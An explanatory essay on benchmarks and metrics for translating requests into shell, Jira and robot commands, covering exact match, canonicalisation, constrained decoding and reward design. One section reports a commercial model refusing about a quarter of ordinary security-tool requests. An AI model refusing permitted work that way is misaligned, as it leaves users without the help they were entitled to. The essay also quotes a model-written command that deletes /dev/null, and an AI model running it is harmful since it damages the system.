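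Suppose the reference is `tar --create --file notes.tar report.txt letter.txt`, which packs two files into an archive, and the model writes `tar -c -v -f notes.tar report.txt`. The tool is right. The model's command has three flags, including both flags in the reference, so flag F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8. One of the two file names is missing, so positional F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. The total score is 0.82, and exact correctness is 0. The extra `-v`, which only displays file names during packing, lowers the total score by 0.07, while leaving the letter out of the archive lowers it by 0.11.

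The total score can be far too high. Flag F1 doesn't compare values, so giving the archive the wrong name doesn't lower the score. Neither does reversing the two file names in a copy command, because positional F1 doesn't check order. If the output and the reference both lack positional arguments, that part counts as fully correct, so `zip --help` scores 0.67 against the reference `tar --help` although it is the wrong program. This could matter because `--help` and `--verbose` are the most common flags in the test set.

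Exact correctness avoids these problems but still depends on the list of aliases. Li and colleagues extracted that list partly by machine and acknowledge that it is incomplete, so some correct commands will be marked wrong. Sometimes the manual is at fault. The `regtree` manual, for example, gives `-V` as the short form of both `--no-values` and `--version`.

### Where the models fail

Li and colleagues tested 24 configurations of open-weight models, three of which they had trained on KaliBench themselves. Each model worked under three conditions. It received the request alone, the request with a list of 20 candidate tools that included the right one, or the request with the list and the tools' documentation. These are the averages:

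| | Request alone | With candidate tools | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool accuracy | 72.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Flag F1 | 45.1% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Positional F1 | 61.1% | 68.2% | 90.1% |
| Exact correctness | 22.3% | 28.3% | 73.1% |

The list of candidates nearly solves the choice of tool, though it is an easy list because the other 19 tools are a random sample and few are likely to suit the request. But exact correctness rises by only six points. Among commands with the right tool, 31% match exactly with the request alone (22.3/72.0), 30% with the list and 77% with documentation. The main difficulty is therefore writing the arguments, especially the flags, rather than choosing the tool.

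Li and colleagues conclude that the models often understand what the user wants but don't know the tools well enough. That probably explains most of the 45-point gain from documentation. But Qwen3-Max wrote the reference commands from the same manuals, so a model given those manuals may be more likely to pick the reference command when several would work. Part of the gain could therefore come from fewer false negatives instead of fewer mistakes.

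The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many correct commands failed to match, so the recall of KaliBench's metric is unknown.

The results for individual tools are another reason for caution. One web scanner has a single request in the test set, and all 24 configurations failed it under all three conditions, even though they almost always chose the right tool. Li and colleagues attribute such results to complicated interfaces, but a reference command that was wrong, or that no reasonable answer would match, would produce the same pattern.

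The highest-scoring model also changes with the conditions. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, leads the open-weight models when given only the request (41.3%) or the list of candidates (52.0%). With documentation, it scores 74.8%, below the 80.9% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores highest with documentation, at 84.5%. The scores with documentation are the relevant ones for an assistant that can look up manuals.

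Even those scores may understate what the models can do with a complete manual. The prompt and documentation had to fit into 8,192 tokens, and the researchers cut any documentation that didn't fit. The cuts might also explain why some models chose the right tool less often with documentation than without it. Gemma 3, for example, fell from 97.3% to 87.0%.

### Commercial models and refusals

Li and colleagues also gave the 5,000 requests, without tool lists or documentation, to three commercial systems. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5.

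| System | Requests answered | Exact correctness, answered requests | Exact correctness, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4,988 | 61.83% | 61.68% |
| Codex | 4,633 | 55.77% | 51.68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,675 | 59.89% | 44.02% |

Claude Opus 5 gave no usable answer to 1,325 requests, which Li and colleagues attribute to its provider's safety restrictions. Counting these requests as errors lowers its score from 59.89% to 44.02% and moves it from ahead of Codex to behind it.

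The lower figure, which counts refusals as failures, is more useful to someone who needs a working assistant for security tools, because a refused request leaves them without a command. It is misleading as a measure of how well a model can write commands. The higher figure, which leaves refusals out, doesn't compare the systems fairly either, because each system answered a different set of requests and the refused ones may be harder or easier than the rest. Scoring only the requests that all three systems answered would fix this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

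These systems also differ from the open-weight models in doing worse on positional arguments than on flags. The open-weight models on average do worse on flags when they have only the request. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 87.4% on flags and 71.5% on positional arguments, and the other two systems show the same pattern. Li and colleagues note this but don't explain it. The metric may account for some of the gap, because positional arguments must be identical. Writing `./report.txt` for `report.txt` counts as an error even though both refer to the same file.

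### Starting from commands that people wrote

A benchmark can start from manuals, as KaliBench does, from existing commands, or from queries that a program assembles. Each starting point makes the test differ from real use in a different way.

*NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) started from existing commands. Ten hired freelancers who knew shell scripting searched forums, tutorials, blogs and course materials for one-line commands. For each command, they copied a one-sentence description from the page or wrote one, which produced 12,609 pairs. Cleaning scripts then removed invalid commands and those with features outside the project's scope, such as loops and code in other programming languages. The final collection has 9,305 pairs, covering 102 programs and 206 flags.

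The main strength of this approach is that it uses commands people actually published. But published commands are not a balanced sample of what people need. The file-search program `find` appears 6,268 times in NL2Bash, while the 52 least common programs together appear 984 times. Much of this imbalance arose because Lin and colleagues first collected 5,413 commands containing `find` as a trial and only later included other programs. A model that is good at `find` will therefore do well on NL2Bash even if it is poor at most other programs.

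Published commands can also be sloppy. For a request to show the five largest files in a folder and its subfolders, one of the collected commands is `du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5`. This command lists folders as well as files, so the first entry is normally the current folder itself.

The descriptions are also biased, because their writers could see the command. One request is to delete empty directories "in minimum 2 levels down" from a starting point. Few users would phrase it that way, but the wording closely follows the flag `-mindepth 2` in the reference command.

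Lin and colleagues' collection has only 1.09 commands per description on average, and they knew it was missing correct answers for many requests. For their main results, they therefore had three freelancers judge each output and used the majority verdict instead of relying on matching. By that standard, the best system at the time got 36% of full commands right on its first attempt.

### Starting from documentation

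Documentation covers tools much more evenly. In KaliBench, an obscure tool starts with about as many requests as a popular one, so the score measures breadth of knowledge. It doesn't estimate how often a typical user would get the right command, because typical users mostly run a few tools.

The requests are also unusually complete, because Qwen3-Max had instructions to include every value, while real users leave things out. Li and colleagues tested whether the wording of the requests mattered, using eight model configurations. With the request alone, synonyms raised the average total score by 0.61 points, casual wording lowered it by 0.55, and grammatical errors and missing words lowered it by 3.20. The models therefore don't depend much on the manual's phrasing. But the test doesn't show what happens when a user forgets to mention a setting, because these changes don't affect how much a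 request specifies.

### Starting from valid queries

The third approach is to generate the commands first and write the requests afterwards. Frank, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Jackal*, used it for the query language of Jira, a program that companies use to track bugs and other tasks, which Jira calls issues. They built 100,000 pairs in four steps:

1. A program combined Jira's data fields into queries with two to five conditions.
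2. Hand-written rules removed implausible combinations, such as issues that are marked as fixed but have nobody assigned to them.
3. The researchers ran each query on a Jira system with over 200,000 issues and kept it only if it returned at least one.
4. A language model turned the queries into requests in four styles: a long explanation, a short phrase, a paraphrase that avoids Jira's own terms, and a literal translation.

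This guarantees that every reference is a valid query that returns something. But it excludes a common kind of question, where the user hopes the answer is "none", such as whether any urgent bugs are still unassigned.

The larger problem is that a request can omit information that its query contains. One published query has five conditions. It selects issues that are unresolved, have "error" in the description, were last updated no later than 1 January 2025, name an affected version, and belong to one of four types, such as Epic or Task. Its short request, "Unresolved issues with error in description", covers only the first two. A model that follows this request exactly will not match the reference, because nothing in the request indicates the other three conditions. The long request includes all five, so comparing the two styles at least shows how much the missing information matters.

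Some conventions in the references are also arbitrary. *Agentic Jackal* (Murali, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, examined the failures of models that could run queries and revise them. For requests about "bugs", the reference sometimes searches issue titles for the word "bug", while the models select issues of the type Bug, which is at least as sensible. Other requests don't indicate whether to search titles or descriptions, and the reference uses one arbitrarily. Such ambiguities and conventions accounted for 58% of failures on short requests and 68% on paraphrased ones.

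In *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, Herzig and Berant (2019) measured how much generated queries and their requests differ from real ones. They used two collections of questions, one about US geography and one about academic papers. They generated queries and stiff descriptions of them from a grammar, then had people rephrase the descriptions.

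The generated queries did not represent the real ones well. In geography, 55% of the generated queries involved negation, as in "state with no rivers", compared with 1% of the real ones. Herzig and Berant inspected 100 generated queries and judged 31 unlikely to come from a real user. The generated queries also covered the structure of only 77% of the real queries about geography and 64% of those about papers.

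The rephrased questions also stayed close to the machine-written wording. One crowd worker wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" where the real question was "What is the longest river in California?" To measure the effect of wording alone, Herzig and Berant had graduate students rephrase machine-written descriptions of the real queries and told them to depart clearly from the original wording. Systems trained on the students' questions still scored about nine points lower on real questions than systems trained on real ones. That gap reflects a difference in training data, so it doesn't show how far off a benchmark score would be, but a test set built this way would have the same unnatural mix of queries and wording.

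### Starting from real requests

The obvious remedy is to collect requests from users and write the commands afterwards. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) did this for part of the test set in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition*, using nearly 1,000 requests that people had typed into Tellina, a public website that translates English into shell commands. Three programmers wrote reference commands, with several alternatives for most requests. The organisers then discarded any command that their parser couldn't parse and reconstruct unchanged, which left about 700 requests.

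Real requests are often incomplete. "Add my username to this user group", for example, contains neither the username nor the group. A system could leave blanks for the user to fill in, or it could write a longer command that looks up the username. Partly for this reason, the competition scored only the programs and flags and ignored the other arguments. This avoided penalizing systems for values that users had never given them, but it also meant that a command could name the wrong file without losing points.

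## What exact match rewards and penalises

Exact match gives no credit for a command that is mostly right, so scores fall quickly as commands get longer. If a model gets each argument right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* arguments right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five arguments and 60% for ten. With 99% accuracy per argument, these figures would be 95% and 90%, so a gain of four points per argument would add 30 points to the score on ten-argument commands.

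In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same commands. On KaliBench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 92.5% for the choice of tool, 87.4% for flags and 71.5% for positional arguments. If errors in these three parts were independent, at most 58% of its commands would be entirely right (0.925 × 0.874 × 0.715). Li and colleagues report that 61.8% were, which is higher than independence would allow but still well below the lowest of the three scores.

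A score of 0 also gives no indication of how bad a mistake is. Westenfelder and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a request to remove all empty folders from `/system/temp`. These are the reference command and the model's answer:

```
find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete

find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete -print; rm -f /dev/null 2>&1
```

The added `-print` is harmless, because it only displays the names of the folders. The added `rm -f /dev/null` deletes a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output, and it corrupted the isolated system the benchmark was running on. A command with either addition alone would have scored 0.

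### Knowing the benchmark's habits

When several commands would do, exact match favours the model that shares the habits of whoever wrote the references. Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *STILTS-NLI*, trained a small model to write commands for STILTS, a program that astronomers use to process tables. They compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a request to convert a catalogue from the FITS format to CSV. All three answers were correct:

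```
tcopy in=input.fits out=output.csv
tcopy in=catalog.fits out=catalog.csv ofmt=csv
stilts tpipe in=your_catalogue.fits out=output_file.csv ofmt=csv
```

The argument `ofmt=csv` is optional, because STILTS can infer the format from the file's name. A good canonical form could remove that difference, but not the differences between file names, which the models had to make up because the request doesn't give any. If a benchmark stored any one of these commands as its reference, the other two would fail. A model trained on the benchmark's examples would have an advantage, since it would have learned which names they usually contain.

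Such a model can also learn mistakes. Some of the training commands in this study give a radius as `20/60`, although STILTS needs a plain number such as 0.33. Shaw and colleagues kept these commands and warn users to correct the model's output by hand. They also drew their 622 test pairs at random from the same collection, so exact match on those pairs could reward a command that doesn't run. They used a similarity score instead of exact match, which they say measures how closely the output resembles the training data, not whether the command is correct.

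### Robot commands from 66 sentences

In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) tested four systems on a test set of 66 requests from HuRIC, a collection of 656 spoken-style requests to robots. The systems had to turn each request into a "frame", a named action with labelled parts. For example, the frame Bringing can have a Theme (the object) and a Goal (the destination).

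| System | Exact match | JSON similarity | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on HuRIC | 36.4% (24 of 66) | 72.3% | 25.8% |
| Hand-written grammar, no language model | 21.2% (14 of 66) | about 42% | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuned model followed by the grammar | 48.5% (32 of 66) | 88.1% | 24.2% |

JSON is a common text format for structured data, and JSON similarity is the Jaccard overlap between the labelled parts of the output and those of the reference. The hybrid system's 88.1% is probably an average over only its valid outputs. The system returned an empty answer for 24.2% of the 66 requests, and if those count as 0, the average over all requests can't exceed 75.8%. If the 88.1% covers only valid outputs, the average over all requests is about 67%.

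The test is too small for the reported totals to establish that the hybrid is better than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model got 24 of 66 requests right (95% Wilson confidence interval 26% to 48%), and the hybrid got 32 (37% to 60%). The intervals overlap, but because both systems answered the same requests, the comparison depends on how many requests only one of them got right, and Huo and colleagues report only the totals. If the hybrid kept all 24 of the fine-tuned model's successes and added eight, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference (*p* = 0.008). If it gained 20 and lost 12, chance would be a reasonable explanation (*p* ≈ 0.2).

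Even if the gain is real, some of it may come from relabelling. The hybrid and the fine-tuned model produced almost the same number of valid outputs, 50 and 49, but 64% of the hybrid's valid outputs matched the reference, compared with 49% of the fine-tuned model's. After the language model has answered, the hybrid's grammar stage replaces synonyms with the corpus's labels, such as "Containing_object" for "Containing_portal". This is useful if the robot accepts only those labels, but it doesn't mean the system interprets more requests correctly.

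The untrained model's 0% is even weaker evidence about understanding. Huo and colleagues describe a prompt that calls the model a helpful robotics assistant and then gives the request. The prompt doesn't seem to list the labels, and a model can hardly be expected to label a laptop "Theme", as the corpus does, without being given that label. The references can also be odd. For "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch", the printed reference includes the laptop but not the book, so a system that included both would score 0.

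Huo and colleagues also report a score of 71.2% from writing grammar rules for each sentence separately. Merging the rules into a single grammar created ambiguities and lowered the score. The 71.2% measures how well a grammar can fit sentences its writers have already seen, so it's a poor guide to how the system would handle new ones.

### Fine-tuning on a closed set of commands

Apple's Voice Control lets people edit text by speaking, but it accepts only fixed phrases. In *VoiceAlign*, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026) built a program that translates looser speech into those phrases, such as "Choose the word meeting" into `SELECT meeting`. They fine-tuned a very small version of Google's Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) on 1,000 synthetic examples and tested it on another 150.

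Fine-tuning raised the model's exact match from 8.05%, or 11.82% with five examples in the prompt, to 90.6%. The gain is far too large to be chance, but the commands came from a small, closed set. The training data had only 195 distinct correct commands, each with about five wordings, and the same language model generated the training and test sets.

The starting score is also low partly because the prompt didn't describe the expected format. The instruction was only to convert the request to the "correct voice control command format". A model that understood every request could still write `Select "meeting"` and score 0. A fairer baseline would include the command templates in the prompt.

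Before the fine-tuning experiment, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah gave a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed instructions and had 12 people use it with Voice Control. In that study, 13.7% of commands failed, mostly because of speech-recognition errors, compared with 26.9% in an earlier study of Voice Control alone. So a model can do much of this translation without fine-tuning if its instructions are good enough. The small model's main advantages are that it runs on a laptop and responds within 200 milliseconds.

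Learning conventions is also a large part of the task here. Voice Control rejects a command in the wrong form, so a mismatch usually means a real failure. The exception is an incomplete request, where the right output is a question to the user. Many wordings would work, but exact match accepts only one.

Convention can account for a large part of a score even when researchers run the commands. In the Bash study, the rate of working commands for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 26% to 58% when Westenfelder and colleagues changed the prompt and extracted the command from the surrounding formatting. Fine-tuning on about 41,000 reference commands helped most of the smaller models but lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 40% and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 61% to 51%. The researchers suspect their fine-tuning method was too limited for the larger models.

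Researchers can separate learning the format's conventions from understanding commands better by documenting the format fully in the prompt, converting every output to canonical form, and then comparing the models before and after training. Neither the HuRIC study nor the VoiceAlign study reports this comparison, so it is unknown how much of their gains came from each.

### Grammar-constrained decoding, step by step

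A grammar can enforce some of these conventions while the model is writing. Take the pump grammar and suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token. Grammar-constrained decoding then works like this:

1. At the start, only `pump` is allowed.
2. Next comes a pump number from 1 to 4.
3. Then the model must choose `--rate`, `-r`, `--duration` or `-d`.
4. If it chooses `--rate`, the next word must be a number.
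5. After the number, it may write a unit, start the duration or end the command.

At each step, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *Z* if token *t* is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

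Suppose the technician has again requested 5 ml/min for ten minutes, and the model has written `pump 2 --rate 5`. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

| Next word | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ml/minute` | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| `l/h` | 0.30 | yes | 0.60 |
| `ml/min` | 0.15 | yes | 0.30 |
| `--duration` | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 |

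The model's first choice was the right unit in a spelling that the pump doesn't accept. Without the grammar, the controller would reject the command and the technician would see an error. With the grammar, the most likely result is a valid command that runs the pump far too fast. Exact match gives both outcomes a 0, although the second is much worse.

But the grammar did double the probability of `ml/min`. Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this. The probability of a complete answer *Y* that the grammar allows becomes *P*(*Y*) divided by the product of the *Z* values along the way. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. If the prompt and the expected format stay the same and the grammar allows the reference, the expected exact-match score can't fall either. In their experiments on reasoning tasks, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones under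 these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

A grammar can also raise the score by imposing a style. If the pump grammar allowed only the canonical form of each command, a plain-text comparison would produce far fewer false negatives, even though the model would be no better at choosing the right command.

Blocking tokens one at a time also distorts how often the model produces each valid command, because each check tests only whether the command is valid so far. Suppose a model starts with the rate half the time and always produces a valid command when it does. The other half of the time it starts with the duration, and then it adds the required rate in only one case out of ten. Without a grammar, 55% of its commands are valid, and one in eleven of those starts with the duration. With the grammar, half of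 its commands start with the duration, because the grammar allows `--duration` and only later forces the model to add a rate where it would normally have ended the command. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that this distortion is greatest where the model gives the allowed tokens little probability. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck (2026) reduce it with a small trained correction that runs nearly as fast as ordinary blocking.

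### When the grammar rejects correct commands

Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee requires a grammar that allows the right answer, which is hard to ensure for a large notation. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a constraint for the programming language TypeScript that didn't support some valid features, such as user-defined types. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82% without the constraint and 72% with it. When the constraint blocked a normal way to continue, models often generated unlikely code until they ran out of time or tokens. In a separate experiment on syntax, a complete constraint improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete constraints reduced results by as much as 97%.

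Results for Bash, the standard Linux shell, are mixed. Westenfelder and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 8B gave very low probability to the first token of the reference command, usually the program name, but much higher probability to the rest. They therefore required each answer to start with a program name from a list and left the rest unconstrained.

| Model | Baseline | Start of answer constrained | Command extracted from formatted answer |
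|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The figures are the shares of commands judged correct after being run. The constrained models had a different prompt from the baseline, so the first two columns don't isolate the effect of the constraint. The third column used the same prompt as the second and has higher scores for every model, so the prompt alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell to 0.08. One possible explanation is that the Qwen models normally begin with formatting marks, and blocking those marks made them produce text they rarely generate. Westenfelder and colleagues report the drop but don't test its cause.

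*Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, from NVIDIA's security team, reports newer and more encouraging results. The team generated grammars for whole commands from the programs' help texts and tested 13 small models on 299 tasks. The average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%, and every model improved. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 16.7% to 59.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B gained one percentage point. Like the complete constraint in Biagiola and colleagues' study, the grammars helped weak models most.

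Part of that gain may have come from a second attempt. If the constrained command had a syntax error, the model received the error message and tried again without the grammar. A test that allowed retries but used no grammar would show how much the retry and the grammar each contributed. Across all models and tasks, the method fixed 676 failures but broke 181 commands that had worked. On tasks with loops and chained commands, the average fell slightly, from 69.4% to 69.0%.

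### Match scores as training rewards

An automatic scoring rule can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Li and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of this method, with eight answers per request.

All-or-nothing rewards work badly when a model rarely succeeds. If each answer has a 5% chance of matching the reference, a set of eight will all fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). They then get the same score, so the model learns nothing about which was better. Partial credit solves this problem, but *MATCH* (2026) points out that a simple sum of partial scores rewards arguments attached to the wrong function. The paper therefore counts arguments only when the function's name is right.

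That safeguard doesn't help when a request has several right answers. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses this reward for a single call with no extra arguments:

reward = 0.2 (valid format) + 0.3 (right function) + 0.5 × (share of arguments that match the reference)

For the request "Deliver 50 ml with pump 2", the reference is `run_pump(pump=2, rate=5, duration=10)`. An answer with a rate of 10 and a duration of 5 also delivers 50 ml, but the only argument it matches is the pump number, so the function scores it 0.67. An answer with a rate of 5 and a duration of 5 delivers only 25 ml, but it matches two arguments and scores 0.83. If a model produced both, training would favour the wrong one. The study uses the same function to evaluate its models, so the evaluation would also score the wrong answer higher.

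KaliBench's reward combines scores for the tool, flags, positional arguments and adherence to the output format with a bonus for an exact match. Li and colleagues used it to train RedSage-Ins, an 8-billion-parameter model for cybersecurity. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference commands. The table shows exact correctness on the 5,000 test requests.

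| Training | Request alone | With candidate tools | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.6% | 34.4% | 77.1% |
| GRPO | 28.1% | 33.0% | 66.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 32.2% | 37.4% | 69.4% |

GRPO clearly helped when the model had no documentation. With documentation, the overall change was small, but many individual results changed. The model trained with GRPO alone matched 537 references that it had missed before training and missed 562 that it had matched, about 17% of its earlier successes. Some of the new errors are real, such as writing `msfvenom -list-formats` instead of `msfvenom -list formats`. Others could be correct alternatives, but exact match scores both kinds as errors.

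Supervised fine-tuning scored higher than GRPO in all three conditions and took 32 minutes, while GRPO took about 28 hours. Adding GRPO after supervised fine-tuning raised the score by a few points without documentation but lowered it by almost eight points with documentation. Supervised fine-tuning alone was therefore the best choice here for an assistant that can read manuals.

The case for match rewards is mostly practical. Two passes through Li and colleagues' 10,512 training prompts, with eight answers per prompt, require about 168,000 scores. Running that many security commands would be slow and sometimes dangerous, and many would fail anyway because their files and addresses don't exist. Matching takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score. The training may also help with other tasks. *ToolRL* (2025) reports that models trained with its tool-use rewards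 beat supervised baselines on benchmarks outside the training data and also did well at answering questions.

The case against exact-match rewards is that they train the model to do things the way the reference does. This is harmless when the alternatives are only different spellings, and a consistent style can even be an advantage. It does more damage when the alternatives are different solutions, because a model that always uses one program may fail on a computer that doesn't have it. KaliBench scores can't show whether this happened to RedSage-Ins, since the reward and the test use the same kind of reference and the same matching rules. A better test would be to sample the model's commands from before and after training and run them on a system that has the necessary files.

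## Correct commands that are marked wrong

Exact match relies on each request having only one right answer, apart from differences in notation. Li and colleagues required this of KaliBench's requests, but Westenfelder and colleagues wrote a second correct Bash command for each of their 300 verified requests. Some of those pairs may differ only in notation, though Westenfelder and colleagues attribute the variety to the many Bash programs that can do the same job. How often exact match marks correct commands wrong therefore depends on how the alternatives differ and which differences the metric removes by converting commands to a canonical form.

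### How two correct commands can differ

Most of the examples below come from Jira Query Language (JQL), the notation for searching Jira's issues.

| Difference | Two equivalent commands | Can a canonical form remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | `rm -rf old` and `rm -fr old` | Yes, where order has no meaning |
| Alias | `created < "2010/12/12"` and `createdDate < "2010/12/12"` | Yes, with a list of aliases |
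| Stated default | `updated < "2010/12/31"` and `updated < "2010/12/31 00:00"` | Yes, with the defaults from the manual |
| Equivalent value | `updated <= "-4w 2d"` and `updated <= "-30d"` | Yes, with a conversion rule |
| Different tool | `sha256sum report.txt` and `openssl dgst -sha256 report.txt` | Only with a special rule for the two tools |
| Different decomposition | `reporter in (tom, jane)` and `reporter = "tom" OR reporter = "jane"` | Sometimes |

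A canonical form can safely merge two commands if the rules of the notation make them equivalent in every situation. The simplest difference is order. *Caruca* (2025), which describes a system that learns what command-line programs do by running them, treats `rm -rf` and `rm -fr` as the same command. But a rule that moved flags freely would fail for `xargs`, which runs another command given as an argument. The `-r` in `xargs -r rm` stops `xargs` from running `rm` when there is nothing to delete, while the `-r` in `xargs rm -r` makes `rm` delete folders as well as files.

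A canonical form has to take its aliases and defaults from the manual. Atlassian's *JQL fields* lists `createdDate` as an alias of `created` and explains that a date without a time means midnight. To find issues dated on or before 12 December 2010, the same page gives both `updated < "2010/12/13"` and `created <= "2010/12/13"`. The version with `<=` also matches an issue dated exactly midnight at the start of 13 December. The results would almost always agree, but a canonical form should still treat `<` and `<=` as different.

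Some equivalent values match only after conversion. In Atlassian's *JQL operators*, `"-4w 2d"` means the past 30 days, the same as `"-30d"`. But some values that look like numbers are names. Murali and colleagues describe searches for version "4.7" that found nothing because the version was named "4.7.0". The rule that made 5 equal to 5.0 for the pump would count such a failed search as a match.

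Equivalent commands are harder to handle when they use different tools. The `sha256sum` and `openssl` commands compute the same fingerprint but print it in different layouts. A benchmark would need a special rule for this pair and for every other pair of programs that overlap. Each rule would have to specify the options for which the two programs agree.

Two commands can break a task into different steps or conditions and still reach the same result. Atlassian states that `reporter IN (tom, jane, harry)` is equivalent to three conditions joined by `OR`, so a canonical form can merge the two versions. Extending such a rule to similar operators is risky. In a question on Atlassian's user forum, McGowen (2026) noted that the documentation states the equivalence for `WAS`, which searches an issue's history, but not for `CHANGED TO`. One person who replied recalled older defects that made such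 operators behave inconsistently.

Other decompositions are equivalent only because of how a particular system works. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate requirements for robots into queries for UPPAAL, a program that checks models of such systems. Of 72 queries, 69 were valid and 25 were identical to the reference. A language model acting as judge accepted another 31, which raised the score from 34.7% to 77.8%.

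Some of the accepted queries put two conditions in a different order, or measured the distance from the human to the robot instead of from the robot to the human. Rewrite rules could handle both differences. But a query can also check whether a robot has reached a room by using either its coordinates or the status of its navigation action. These two checks are equivalent only if the model of the robot marks the action as finished exactly when the robot arrives, which a general rule about the notation can't establish.

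The 77.8% depends heavily on the judge. In a factory scenario, the judge accepted all 25 valid queries that differed from the reference, but it accepted 6 of 19 in the other two scenarios. If all 25 factory queries were accepted wrongly, the total would fall to 43.1%. The judge was also instructed to tolerate small differences in time limits, so some accepted queries may not be strictly equivalent to the reference.

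No set of rewriting rules can catch every pair of equivalent commands in a language as powerful as Bash, because equivalence is undecidable in general. However, most benchmarks also leave out rules that would be easy to write.

### Jackal's Jira queries

Jackal is an extreme example. Frank and colleagues tested 23 language models on 5,000 pairs of requests and Jira queries from the benchmark, giving the models a list of Jira's fields with each request. They scored every query in three ways and averaged the results over all models.

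| Measure | When a query scores 1 | Average score | Queries out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Its text is identical to the reference, apart from surrounding spaces | 0.0008 | about 4 |
| Canonical exact match | Its text is identical after normalising spacing, operators and keywords | 0.099 | about 495 |
| Execution accuracy | It returns the same set of issues as the reference | 0.517 | about 2,585 |

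Of the queries that execution accuracy counts as correct, exact match accepts only about one in 650, and canonical exact match about one in five. Normalisation closes 19% of the gap between exact match and execution accuracy.

The reason is that it changes very little. Frank and colleagues describe it as collapsing whitespace and normalising operators and keywords such as `AND`, `OR` and `IN`, which apparently means making their letter case uniform. Consider one of the published references:

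```
updated <= -90d AND issuetype in ("Epic")
```

The query finds issues of type Epic that nobody has updated for 90 days. All the following queries should return the same issues, but the normalisation as described would match only the one with `IN` in capitals.

| Query | Difference from the reference | Canonical match |
|---|---|---|
| `updated <= -90d AND issuetype IN ("Epic")` | Letter case | yes |
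| `updated <= -90d AND issuetype = "Epic"` | Operator for a single value | no |
| `issuetype in ("Epic") AND updated <= -90d` | Order of the conditions | no |
| `updated <= "-90d" AND issuetype in ("Epic")` | Quotation marks | no |
| `updatedDate <= -90d AND issuetype in ("Epic")` | Alias | no |

The references follow conventions that a model has no way to predict. They put even a single issue type in a list, and they leave out the quotation marks that Atlassian tells users to put around relative dates. A fuller canonical form could remove all the differences in this table, so the score of 0.099 reflects the weakness of this particular normalisation and is poor evidence of what canonicalisation can achieve.

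The order of conditions alone can't explain the low score. A quarter of the requests are literal translations that keep the order of the reference query, and the models' queries returned the right issues for 89.3% of these. Even if every canonical match came from a literal request, only 39.6% of the literal requests would have matched (4 × 0.099). At least 49.7% of them therefore led to a correct query that failed to match.

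The single-value lists are a likely cause of mismatches. In the literal request for the query above, the issue type "is Epic", which most naturally becomes `issuetype = "Epic"`. Frank and colleagues don't report how often each difference caused a mismatch, so this is a guess.

Exact-match scores also vary greatly between tests of the same language. Frank and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o matched the reference for 54% of 218 Jira requests, while no model exceeded 0.6% on Jackal. Nobody has released the earlier study's data, so readers can't check whether its references were closer than Jackal's to what models normally write.

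The choice of metric can also change how models rank. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o Mini had the highest canonical exact match, at 13.6%, but ranked 14th and 17th for execution accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest execution accuracy, at 60.3%.

Execution accuracy depended mostly on the style of the request:

| Style of request | Average of 23 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
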